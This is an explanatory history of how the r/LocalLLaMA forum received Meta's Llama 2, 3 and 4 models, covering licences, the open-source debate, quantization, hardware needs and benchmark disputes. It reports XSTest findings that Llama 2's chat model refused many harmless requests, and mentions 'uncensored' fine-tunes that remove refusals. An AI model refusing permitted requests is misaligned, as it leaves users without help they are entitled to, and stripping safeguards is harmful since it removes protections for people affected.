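# How r/LocalLLaMA received Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4

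## The forum and the Llama 2 licence, 2023

r/LocalLLaMA is a discussion forum on Reddit for people who run large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on their own computers. It opened in March 2023 and takes its name from Llama, Meta's family of models. Its stated purpose was to discuss Llama. In practice, as *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (2024) records, members also discussed technology policy, code, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by early 2024 the forum ranked in the top five percent on Reddit by size. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, put it in the top one percent by April 2025. They also cite a 2023 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that he pretty much trusted only two evaluations of language models: Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers,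 and the comments on r/LocalLLaMA. The forum's threads appear here as published accounts report them (a peer-reviewed study, press reports, researchers' newsletters, recaps that record titles and scores), and not from Reddit's own pages.

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023 and gave it only to researchers who applied, on terms that ruled out commercial use. About a week later somebody put the model's weights on BitTorrent, and a link on the message board 4chan made them available to everyone. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without help from the company that trained it. Hobbyists now had a capable model, though they had no licence to use it. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta told the press it would continue to share its research.

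They also had a way to run it. By 11 March, the programmer Simon Willison was running the 13B version (13 billion weights, or parameters) on his laptop with llama.cpp, a program that the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov had released the day before. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, explained that the program uses quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 4 instead of 16, with some loss of quality. He also guessed that Llama would end up as a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its terms. Meanwhile, volunteers were starting to make fine-tunes, models that they trained further for their own purposes.

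A simple rule for the memory a model needs, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by 8. It gives these figures for the sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released that July.

| Llama 2 size | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Released in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | yes |
| 13B | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | yes |
| 34B | 68 GB | 17 GB | no |
| 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | yes |

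Actual files are a little larger (Willison's 4-bit 7B model took 4 GB), and the conversation also takes up memory. The best consumer graphics cards of the time had 24 GB of memory.

### What the licence allowed, and to whom

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, with a base model and a chat-tuned version at each size. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), reported that the 70B model scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 70.0 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It was well behind on coding, scoring 29.9 against GPT-3.5's 48.1. In its announcement, Meta (2023) called Llama 2 "the next generation of our open source large language model" and said it was free for research and commercial use. By early on 19 July, Willison (2023) had linked to instructions for running the 13B model on a Mac.

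Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives anyone who accepts it a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. This was a large change for hobbyists running a leaked model on a laptop. Three conditions caused the trouble, and they affect very different people.

The licence's best-known condition is in section 2. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users, counting its affiliates, must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its discretion. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) listed Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft as companies over the limit, along with two that the analyst Ben Thompson had added, Snap (750 million) and Telegram (800 million). It also noted that Twitter was small enough to use Llama 2 freely. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough*, added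 TikTok and WeChat. The condition therefore applied to a handful of firms, nearly all of them Meta's rivals.

Users are also counted only once, for the month before the release date. On a plain reading, a start-up that reached a billion users in 2025 would keep its Llama 2 licence, while Snap could not qualify by losing users. Microsoft was far over the limit but was still Meta's preferred partner for the release, so in practice the clause makes big companies negotiate. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, told Robison that he would be excited to see any machine learning product grow large enough for the clause to matter. ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million users.

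Clause 1.b.v got less attention, but it has no size threshold, so it also applies to much smaller users. Nobody who accepts the licence may use Llama 2, or anything it produces, "to improve any other large language model". A forum member who has the 70B write ten thousand sample answers may train Llama 2 7B on them, because the clause exempts Llama 2 and its derivatives, but training anybody else's model on them would breach the licence. The same seems to be true of training the first Llama, which the exemption does not mention.

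People on the forum do fine-tune models on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written. When Lee and colleagues sorted the forum's posts by subject, one group of 333 was about this. The clause has a gap, though. The agreement binds people who accept it or who use or distribute the "Llama Materials", which it defines as the model and its documentation, not its outputs. Someone who only downloads a stranger's file of Llama 2 answers has arguably agreed to nothing. Meta would have struggled to police hobbyists in any case. A company with lawyers and a product to sell had more reason to worry. Meta loosened the rule in 2024.

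The licence incorporates an acceptable use policy by reference, which applies to every user, from hobbyists to Snap. The policy prohibits a range of uses, including certain work with controlled substances and critical infrastructure, and the licence also requires users to obey applicable law. Anyone who redistributes the model, including a volunteer who uploads a quantized copy or a fine-tune, must also include the agreement and a notice of Meta's copyright. This is a chore, but open source licences commonly require something similar.

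### Was it open source?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, said the Llama 2 licence did not meet it. The definition bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups (point 5) or fields of endeavour (point 6). According to the Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the user threshold violates point 5 and the use policy violates point 6. The Initiative described what Meta offered as "resources available to some users under some conditions".

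The Initiative objected to Meta's use of the name while shutting out competitors, but did not dispute its right to shut them out. It also objected to the use policy, which most people would find harmless, because nobody can know in advance what a tool will be good for. It argued that Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets because no one had written a list of approved purposes, and that even a rule to obey the law causes difficulty where laws conflict or are unjust.

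Meta defended the release by citing benefits that a model can have without being open source. Touvron and colleagues argued that releasing models openly, "when done safely", does more good than harm, that outside researchers could reproduce and improve the safety work, and that other companies would not have to pay for the same training again. According to the statement IT-Online quoted, start-ups and researchers would also get tools they could hardly build themselves.

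Meta addressed the definition itself only later. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI, and Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) quoted a Meta spokesperson's reply that no single definition exists and that the older ones cannot cope with today's AI. The reply has some merit, since nobody has settled whether "source" should include the training data. But it does not justify the user threshold, which would stop even a text editor from qualifying as open source. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* likewise argued that the Llama 3 licences fail the older definition, regardless of the new one.

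Plenty of people who liked the release conceded that it wasn't open source. Lambert added a correction the next day to *Llama 2*, his release-day analysis for Interconnects, saying that he had fixed the title and that the model was technically not open source. He still thought it a huge step, and told Robison that it was far more open than any comparable model of the past few years. He seems right about both the label and the model's relative openness.

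### Purists and pragmatists

The best evidence of how the forum itself divided is a study that Lee and colleagues presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025. Because that was too much to read closely, they used software to group the posts into 56 topics, picked 23 that were relevant to their questions, and drew mainly on the most-commented posts in those. They report two sizes for the final sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments, and don't explain the difference. One author labelled all the passages by theme, and the team met regularly to debate the labels.

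Threads with the most comments tend to be those where people disagree, so the sample probably makes the forum look more quarrelsome than it is. The quotations are also undated. A remark about Meta's openness could come from the week Llama 2 was released or from eighteen months later, so none of them can be read as a reaction to the July 2023 licence in particular.

Lee and colleagues found a group they call open source purists, who want to protect the meaning of "open source" but disagree about what it is. Some purists hold that a model is open source only if outsiders can rebuild it, which takes the training data and training code as well as the weights. One of them, a researcher, complained that "not a single paper since transformers" was replicable. Llama 2 fails this test because Meta did not publish its training data, which it described as a new mix from public sources.

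Other purists argue from long-standing practice in software licensing, where a game can be open source even if its artwork is not, provided that users may supply their own. They treat weights like the artwork, so for them it is enough that the code for running the model is open. Llama 2 fails this seemingly much easier standard too, because Meta's licence covers the code as well as the weights. The first Llama would have passed, because Meta had released its code under the GPL, a standard open source licence, although nobody on the forum had permission to use the model.

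The pragmatists judge Llama 2 by what a person can do with it. Their best argument is that individuals lack the computing power to retrain it. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless", and another pointed out that even with Meta's full dataset and code, people could not retrain the model in their bedrooms. Meta's own figures support this. Training the 7B took 184,320 hours on A100 chips, or about 21 years on a single chip, and the 70B would have taken nearly 200 years. For someone with one graphics card, the weights are most of what is worth having. Pragmatists add that the commercial limits are far above anything an individual or an ordinary business will reach, and that many of the forum's favourite projects would not exist without Meta's models. One asked whether members could "all be at least a bit more grateful".

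Forum members explicitly described Meta's strategy as giving the model away, letting volunteers build tools around it for free, and putting pressure on competitors that charged for theirs. They considered this a fair trade as long as Meta kept its side of it.

The pragmatists have much the better argument about retraining, but their case on the licence is weaker than it sounds. They argue that its limits are too high to affect ordinary users, which is true only of the 700-million-user threshold. The ban on using Llama 2 to improve other models applies even to a student with a second-hand graphics card. People who said they ran models at home to escape a supplier's control had still accepted a supplier's list of permitted uses, even if no one was likely to enforce it.

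Lee and colleagues conclude that members think about openness pragmatically, but their table has 58 passages under "terminological rigor" and only 32 under pragmatism about openness, so the purists were more than a fringe. The table counts passages rather than people, so it doesn't show which camp was larger. The 219 passages about building things with open models do support the view that members were practical.

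### The missing 34B and the refusals

Two other complaints had nothing to do with the licence. Meta trained a 34B model and published its scores, but held it back because of what Touvron and colleagues called "a lack of time to sufficiently red team", meaning to test it by deliberately trying to draw out harmful answers. At 4 bits, it was the only Llama 2 size that would have made good use of a 24 GB card. Owners of such cards could drop to the new 13B or stay with the first Llama's 33B, which beat the new 13B on seven of the eight scores in Meta's summary, all except mathematics. In release week, readers elsewhere passed on forum comments that treated the 34B's absence as suspicious. The comments said correctly that it did worse than the 13B at mathematics (24.2 against 28.7). They also said that it barely improved on the 13B otherwise, which is wrong for MMLU, where its 62.6 is more than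 halfway from the 13B's 54.8 to the 70B's 68.9. Commenters also noticed that the chips used to train it had run at 350 watts instead of 400, but Meta had two clusters with different power limits, so this probably shows only where the training took place. Meta did release a 34B in August 2023 as part of Code Llama, which it had trained further on programming.

The chat version of Llama 2 refused some harmless requests. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones and read the answers by hand. With the system prompt that Meta first recommended (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the 70B chat model refused 38% of them outright and another 21.6% in part. It refused 24 of 25 questions about things like violence in video games, and when asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned about illegal drugs. Without the system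 prompt, it refused 14% outright and 15.6% in part. Meta dropped the prompt after an early draft of the paper and other criticism. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright. A 7B model from the French company Mistral refused almost nothing, but it also complied with more of the test's unsafe requests than any other model. Because the safe questions were written to resemble dangerous ones, the 38% figure does not estimate how often Llama 2 refused ordinary users. Forum users could avoid refusals with "uncensored" fine-tunes, which Lee and colleagues describe as popular there. Volunteers could make these from Llama 2's base models, which had not gone through the chat training.

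## Llama 3 and the 405B model, 2024

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, 8B and 70B, each with a base model and a chat-tuned version. It trained both sizes on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), up from 2 trillion for Llama 2. Willison (2024), in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, relayed Karpathy's point that for the 8B this was 75 times the amount recommended under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text. By that standard, a larger model trained on less text would have made better use of the same computing power. But the hardware needed to run a model at home depends on its size, not on how much text it was trained on, so home users benefited from the extra training.

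In a comparison on the forum, Llama 3's 8B chat model beat Llama 2's 70B chat model across various tasks, according to *Llama-3-70b is GPT-4-level Open Model* (AI News, 2024), an issue of a newsletter that summarises AI discussions on Reddit, X and Discord. Language models write the summaries and some contain mistakes, so the details need caution. Meta's own figures are a little less favourable to the 8B. AI News (2024) later reported that it scored 65 on MMLU and Llama 3 70B scored 81, while Llama 2 70B had scored 68.9. The comparison is rough because Meta did not run the test the same way each time. Still, the 8B, which takes 4 GB at 4 bits and could run on almost any gaming PC, had come close to a model that takes 35 GB.

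AI News (2024) reported that forum members also praised the 70B for following formatting instructions and giving short answers without boilerplate. On release day, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024) that the evaluations and the "release vibes" were solid.

AI News (2024) collected some members' reservations on 22 April. In one user's tests, WizardLM-2-8x22B, a Microsoft fine-tune that needs about twice the memory, beat the 70B in reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. In another test, on questions about business documents, the 70B fell short of GPT-4, contrary to the newsletter's headline three days earlier. The 70B had reached the top five on Chatbot Arena and roughly tied GPT-4 Turbo for first place in English, but members were already saying that the ranking had become less useful because chat-tuned models such as Llama 3 could game it.

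### A short memory and a missing size

Karpathy's one disappointment was the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Llama 3's window was 8,192 tokens (about 6,000 English words), twice the size of Llama 2's but small for 2024. Within five days the forum had a version of the 8B with a 16,000-token window.

Meta also released nothing between 8B and 70B. The owner of a 24 GB card could run the 8B without quantization, in 16 GB, but the 70B did not fit even at 4 bits. Quantizing it to 2 bits reduces it to 17.5 GB. One forum user did roughly this and got about 9,600 tokens before the text became incoherent. Heavy quantization may not have been the cause, since 9,600 tokens is more than the model's context window. Google's Gemma 2, which came in 9B and 27B, later filled the gap. It topped an informal forum poll in mid-July, according to AI News' *Gemma 2 tops /r/LocalLlama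 vibe check* (2024).

### Faulty files and low-bit versions

Many of the early problems came from the tools around the model. Llama 3 expects a marker at the beginning of each text, and some training programs left it out, which raised the error or broke the training run. A forum post reminded people to check for it. Lee and colleagues list another thread about a bug in converting Llama 3 to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. Users also complained of repetition and loops on the Discord server of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, according to AI News' *Meta Llama 3 (8B, 70B)* (2024). Lee and colleagues argue that companies should make their models work with the popular tools from the first day, because volunteers otherwise spend their time on repairs.

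Members also suspected that quantization itself damaged Llama 3 more than earlier models. One thread in the study's list is titled "Quantizing Llama 3 8B seems more harmful". Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization*, measured the damage from about ten quantization methods.

The simplest method takes the smallest and largest weights, spaces 2^N levels evenly between them, where N is the number of bits, and rounds every weight to the nearest level. The gap between levels is (largest − smallest) / (2^N − 1). For weights from −0.3 to 0.3, the gap is 0.04 at 4 bits and 0.2 at 2 bits, where only four values remain. A single unusually large weight widens the range and makes the rounding coarser for all the others, so better methods give each small group of weights its own range. One of these, GPTQ, also adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate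 for the errors so far. Huang and colleagues got these results with GPTQ and groups of 128 weights:

| Bits per weight | 8B: memory | 8B: perplexity | 8B: common-sense score | 70B: memory | 70B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 6.1 | 68.6% | 140 GB | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4 GB | 6.5 | 67.3% | 35 GB | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3 GB | 8.2 | 61.7% | 26 GB | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2 GB | 210 | 36.2% | 17.5 GB | 11.9 |

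Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The common-sense score is an average over five multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 35%. At 2 bits, this 8B model scored about the same as guessing would. At 4 bits the loss was small, about 2% across the methods according to the paper.

Within days of the release, a forum member compared 20 versions of the Llama 3 chat models and reached much the same result. Versions at 4 bits and above did very well, and 1-bit versions were clearly worse. An ordinary 4-bit download was therefore mostly safe if the file was sound.

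The paper is also relevant to owners of 24 GB cards. Huang and colleagues tried six methods of compressing the 70B to 2 bits, and none got its perplexity below 9.5. The uncompressed 8B scored 6.1 and takes slightly less memory, so by this measure it was the better choice. The paper did not cover the GGUF methods that many hobbyists use, which may do better.

*An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern as in Llama 3 in a Chinese family of models, which stayed competitive at moderate bit widths but got markedly worse at very low ones. The loss of accuracy at 4 bits also depends on the task. In *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B analysed 82 interview transcripts. The 4-bit versions already lost accuracy, while the 8-bit versions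 stayed closest to the reference analysis.

### The 405B leaks

Meta had said in April that a model of more than 400 billion parameters was still in training. Weights, test scores and a model card were circulating on 22 July, the day before Meta released the model as part of Llama 3.1. A forum thread offered the 405B base model through Hugging Face and BitTorrent and credited 4chan, where the first Llama had also leaked.

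Some members doubted that the file was real, though the size given in the thread, 764 GiB (about 820 GB), was close to the 810 GB that 405 billion 16-bit weights should take up. Others wondered whether Meta had leaked it on purpose as marketing. Nobody seems to have produced evidence of that, and Meta had little need for a deliberate leak a day before the launch.

Members also went through the leaked scores. A thread about figures from Microsoft's Azure service drew 268 comments, and another covered scores that put the 405B ahead of GPT-4 on several tests. AI News judged that the 405B still trailed the best commercial models and that the 8B had improved most. The 8B's MMLU score rose from 65 to 73, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 29 to 52. The 70B went from 81 to 86 on MMLU. All the sizes now had a context window of 128,000 tokens, which in principle resolved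 the main complaint from April, but one member who tried the 8B on a long story found that it lost track of a character's presumed death, and went back to a Mistral model.

AI News (2024) and AI News' *Mistral Large 2 + RIP Mistral 7B, 8x7B, 8x22B* (2024) recorded the forum's threads from launch week. A thread's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and these were the busiest:

| Subject of thread | Score | Comments |
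|---|---|---|
| Official release of Llama 3.1 | 910 | 373 |
| Mark Zuckerberg's letter in favour of "open source AI" | 794 | 122 |
| Leaked 405B base model | 589 | 314 |
| Azure benchmark figures | 349 | 268 |
| "If you have to ask how to run 405B locally" | 287 | 122 |

The counts are safer evidence than the newsletter's summaries, one of which describes 7B and 13B versions of Llama 3.1 that do not exist.

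### A model that few could run

The post under the last of those titles said that anyone who had to ask could not do it, and people joked about running the model on a Nintendo 64. By the memory rule, the 405B at 4 bits takes 405 × 4 / 8 = 202.5 GB, or nine 24 GB cards, before any room for the conversation. One member planned to try with seven cards, which hold 168 GB, so part of the model would have had to go in the computer's much slower ordinary memory. Others suggested two A100s, whose 160 GB would allow about 3 bits per weight. The cheapest suggestion was to rent a server with terabytes of ordinary memory for $200 to $250 a month and accept one or two tokens per second, or about four to eight minutes for a 500-token answer.

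Members nevertheless had good reasons to welcome it. Nearly every company selling access to models offered the 405B at launch, and the developers of one such service, glhf.chat, posted on the forum and fixed faults as members reported them. Using a hosted model means sending text to somebody else's computer, which many members wanted to avoid. But with open weights, several companies can offer the same model and compete on price, and customers can switch between them. One member said unannounced changes to a commercial service had broken their work, whereas a downloadable model at least gives people a fixed version to return to.

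The 405B could also help people who never used it directly, because its answers could be used to train smaller models. AI News reported widespread speculation that Meta had made the new 8B and 70B this way, which would mean that members running those models on their own machines were already benefiting from the 405B.

In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, Willison placed the 405B in the GPT-4 class, competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert called it the first open-weight model to compete with GPT-4. Forum members asked why OpenAI would not now release the weights of the much older GPT-3.5. In a thread called "The final straw for LMSYS", they also mocked Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran, for ranking the small GPT-4o mini second overall.

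### Training on Llama's answers

Llama 2's licence would have prohibited using the 405B to train other models, and in April 2024 people on several Discord servers complained that Llama 3's licence still restricted this. The Llama 3.1 licence explicitly allowed training other models on the model's outputs.

According to Lambert, Meta required any model made with Llama's help to have a name starting with "Llama" and to come under the Llama licence, which limits use. Commercial products also had to display "Built with Llama". A student could now publish a Mistral model trained on the 405B's answers, but would have to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Lambert thought these terms onerous. For a hobbyist, they are a minor burden in exchange for permission to do what people on the forum were already doing. A company with its own brand has much more reason to object, since it would have to put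 Meta's branding on its product if it used a few thousand Llama answers as training data.

### Motives, regulation and misuse

Few members thought Meta was being charitable. One wrote that its releases were "not (just) out of the goodness of their hearts", and Lee and colleagues counted 94 passages about openness as a business strategy. Members pointed to the free tools Meta got from volunteers and to a tactic called commoditizing the complement, in which a company lowers the price of whatever people need alongside the thing it sells. Meta earns its money elsewhere, so free models cost it less than they would cost a company that depends on selling access to them. Members did not hold this against Meta. Some ran businesses themselves, selling fine-tuned models or installing them for companies.

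Members were much more hostile to regulation, the subject of 85 passages. Many saw "safety" as a cover for large companies that wanted to keep competitors out. They particularly objected to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Members said that nobody can build such a "kill switch" into a file that strangers have already copied. They were right, but amendments in June answered much of this objection by limiting the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

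A launch-week thread complained that the EU's AI Act, which was already law, treated the 405B as a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which for 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens gives about 3.6 × 10^25. That put the 405B well over the threshold, which measures computing power, not harm the model has done.

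Members argued that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available, and that a ban would push people towards "a random torrent" instead of trusted sites. Safety researchers object that open weights have no "undo button", as Lee and colleagues summarise. A company can correct or withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot take back published weights, and users can alter them directly until the model no longer refuses any request.

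The forum's reply about bad actors does not answer this objection. Scammers existed before language models, but what matters is whether a release lets them do more harm and whether anyone can reverse it. Some members accepted that nobody can, and welcomed releases because "enforcement becomes pointless" once the weights are out. In an April 2024 discussion, members made the better argument that the supposedly dangerous answers people quoted were mostly basic overviews of widely known information. That is a reasonable defence of Llama 3, but it gets weaker with each more capable release.

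### Llama 3.2 and 3.3

Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024, with small text models (1B and 3B) and the first Llama models that could read images (11B and 90B). Lambert remembered "a weird, very underperforming vision release" that was outshone by Molmo, a rival released the same day. But AI News' *Llama 4's Controversial Weekend Release* (2025) said that updates like 3.2 were "just as well received" as Llama 3. Both are short recollections from April 2025, when earlier releases looked good compared with Llama 4.

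They may also have had different models in mind. The 3B takes 1.5 GB at 4 bits, and the threads that Lee and colleagues studied include one about running it on a phone. The vision models were harder to use. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, did not support them until November (Willison, 2024, *Ollama*). The 11B was then a 7.9 GB download, but the 90B probably needed about 88 GB of memory.

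Meta released Llama 3.3, a single 70B model, on 6 December. Lambert judged its chat training much improved but called the release largely a minor update. At 4 bits it needed 35 GB, the same as the 70B model from April, and Meta still had no text model between 8B and 70B.

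## The disappointment with Llama 4, April 2025

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Scout has 109 billion parameters and a context window of 10 million tokens, nearly eighty times that of Llama 3.1. Maverick has 400 billion parameters. Both can read images. Meta also announced Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, but was still training it.

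Meta released Llama 4 on a Saturday, a strange day for a major product launch. Interconnects pointed out that an entry in Meta's code repository suggests the company had planned to release it the following Monday. Mark Zuckerberg said the models were released then because they were ready. The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025) cited an earlier report that Meta had delayed Llama 4 several times because it missed the company's technical targets.

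Forum members already had good alternatives, most of them Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came in seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, including 14B and 32B, which Meta had skipped with Llama 3. DeepSeek had released the latest version of its V3 model under the MIT licence, an open source licence with almost no conditions. V3 has 671 billion parameters, so few members could run it at home, but it was now the model they compared Meta's with.

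### Fast models that did not fit

Llama 4 was the first Llama to use a mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model such as Llama 3.3 70B uses every weight to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router selects among them for each token. In Maverick, every second layer has 128 of these experts plus a shared one, and each token goes through the shared expert and one of the 128. Only 17 billion of Maverick's 400 billion parameters are therefore active for each token. Scout has 16 experts and also uses 17 billion parameters per token.

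The next token may need a different expert, so all of them have to stay in memory. The computing work per token therefore depends on the active parameters, but the memory depends on the total. The rule used for the earlier Llamas gives these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 32B | 32B | 16 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 70B | 35 GB |
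| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 17B | 55 GB |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 17B | 200 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 37B | 336 GB |

Scout needs about a quarter of the computation per token that Llama 3.3 70B does, but more than 1.5 times the memory. A member who had bought two 24 GB cards to run Llama 3.3 could not fit Scout on them at 4 bits. Meta correctly advertised that Scout fits on a single H100, but an H100 is a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory.

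Macs suited the new design better, because they can have a lot of memory and their slower processors matter less when few parameters are active. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, relayed one developer's measurements from a Mac with an M3 Ultra chip. The 4-bit Scout took 61 GB and produced about 47 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

Owners of a single graphics card could also run Scout, with compromises. Unsloth, a company that publishes fine-tuning tools and quantized models, made a version with most of its weights at 1.78 bits and said it ran at about 20 tokens per second on a 24 GB card. The file is 33.8 GB, so part of it must have been in the computer's ordinary memory. Unsloth recommended at least 2.42 bits for good results, and members already had reason to be wary of such low precision after Llama 3.

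Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that Meta had designed Llama 4 for the wrong people. A company serving a model to thousands of users at once pays for computing on every token, so it gains a lot from having few active parameters, whereas hobbyists and academics are usually short of memory. He thought the standard open model should be a family of models in many sizes, and that Qwen 2.5 came closest to this. He named r/LocalLLaMA as a community that was "not happy with Llama 4".

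### The threads

AI News listed six threads about Llama 4 in its recap of the forum's launch weekend, none of them favourable:

| Thread | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| "Meta's Llama 4 Fell Short" | 1,791 | 175 |
| Alleged resignation letter from Meta's GenAI division | 922 | 218 |
| "Llama 4 is open - unless you are in the EU" | 602 | 242 |
| Zuckerberg's plan to replace mid-level engineers with AI | 381 | 62 |
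| What happened to a model trained on 100,000 GPUs | 256 | 85 |
| Departure of Meta's head of AI research | 166 | 31 |

The top thread's score was nearly double the 910 for the official release of Llama 3.1. The forum had grown in the meantime, so the comparison somewhat overstates the complaint's popularity. The thread about the EU drew the most comments, although its score was a third of the top thread's. This was probably because it gave people something to argue about, while those who agreed that Llama 4 was a letdown could simply upvote.

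In the top post, a user was "really disappointed" with both models and suspected that 17 billion parameters was too few. The user described this as the size of an expert, but it is the total number of parameters active for each token. The guess is plausible, since even Qwen 2.5 32B uses nearly twice as many parameters per token, but nobody in the recap tested it. One commenter remembered rumours that Meta had considered not releasing Llama 4 because it compared so badly with DeepSeek.

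Several members thought Meta had wasted its resources. The thread about 100,000 GPUs contrasted them with DeepSeek's smaller supply, and a commenter objected that Meta's announcement mentioned only 32,000. That number was for Behemoth. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of published details, gives 7.38 million chip-hours for Scout and Maverick together. A cluster of 100,000 chips could supply that in about three days, so Meta had not spent months of its largest cluster's time on the two released models.

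### Coding and long text

Meta said that Scout was more powerful than all earlier Llamas, but its own figures, which the compilation reproduces, don't quite support this. Scout beat Llama 3.3 70B by 74.3 to 68.9 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but scored slightly lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 32.8 against 33.3. For a member who mostly wanted help with code, Scout was faster but needed 20 GB more memory and gave no better answers.

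Independent coding tests were worse for Meta. Aider, an open source coding assistant, has a benchmark of 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that a model gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the results of the failed tests before the second. It has to edit files correctly as well as know how to program. Maverick scored about the same as Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, according to FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad*. The Qwen model specialises in code, so this was a hard comparison for a general model, but it was the one that mattered to people with a 24 GB card, who could run Qwen but not Maverick. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had led in February with 64.9%, according to Willison's (2025) *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*.

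The Llama 4 models did less badly on BigCodeBench, another programming test. AI News relayed results that ranked Maverick 41st and Scout 97th out of 192 models. On the test's harder questions, Maverick did about as well as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Scout's long context window was its most striking feature but had the least evidence behind it. Meta trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to handle longer ones. Most of the layers that relate tokens to each other also encode their positions, and a model can make mistakes at positions that didn't occur in its training. Meta mixed in layers with no position information, which should be less affected by a text's length. It offered two pieces of evidence that this worked. One was a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find one planted fact in a long text and can succeed with little more than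 a good search. The other was a measure of how well Scout predicted 10 million tokens of code.

Almost nobody could try Scout's full context window. Willison found that the companies hosting Scout at launch allowed 128,000 or 328,000 tokens, and according to Meta's example code, eight H100s could handle 1.4 million. DeepLearning.AI's *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that early users on Reddit saw quality start to drop at 32,000 tokens, though it did not name the subreddit.

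Fiction.LiveBench, from the writing site Fiction.live, is a tougher test of long-text comprehension. Epoch AI describes it as 36 questions about 30 stories, with each story in several lengths. To answer, a model has to follow the order of events, work out what the characters know and infer what the story only implies. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gave the scores at 120,000 tokens: 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.1% for Maverick and 15.6% for Scout. Maverick was no better than Llama 3.3 70B.

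With so few questions, each is worth about three points. Maverick's lead over Scout is only four or five answers and may not mean much, but Gemini's lead over both is far too large to be luck. OpenAI's o3 soon scored 100% at the same length, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark*. Scout scored poorly at about one eightieth of its advertised context window.

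### The resignation letter

The thread with the second-highest score passed on a Chinese post by somebody who claimed to have resigned from GenAI, the Meta division that built Llama 4. The writer alleged that the model kept falling short of the best open models, and that company leaders suggested "blending test sets from various benchmarks" into its later training to produce presentable scores by the end of April. If true, this would be serious, because a model trained on the test questions scores well without getting better at the work the test is supposed to measure.

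Despite the score of 922, some commenters advised being skeptical of the letter, and one wondered if it was an April Fool's joke. Another posted a denial from someone in Meta's AI group, who asked for evidence. Others accepted the story, including one who called the practice fraud. In a separate thread, a member said a Meta employee had told them about the blending of test data, but this was also hearsay.

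The letter's writer also said that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for similar reasons, apparently meaning Joelle Pineau. According to AI News, the top post on the forum went further and said that Meta had fired her. Pineau had announced her departure on 1 April, four days before the release, and gave 30 May as her last day. She ran FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, which is separate from GenAI, as one commenter pointed out. Lambert thought her departure was probably unrelated to Llama 4. This was the only part of the letter that outsiders could easily check. It was right that she was leaving, but nobody produced evidence that benchmarks were the reason.

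Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that".

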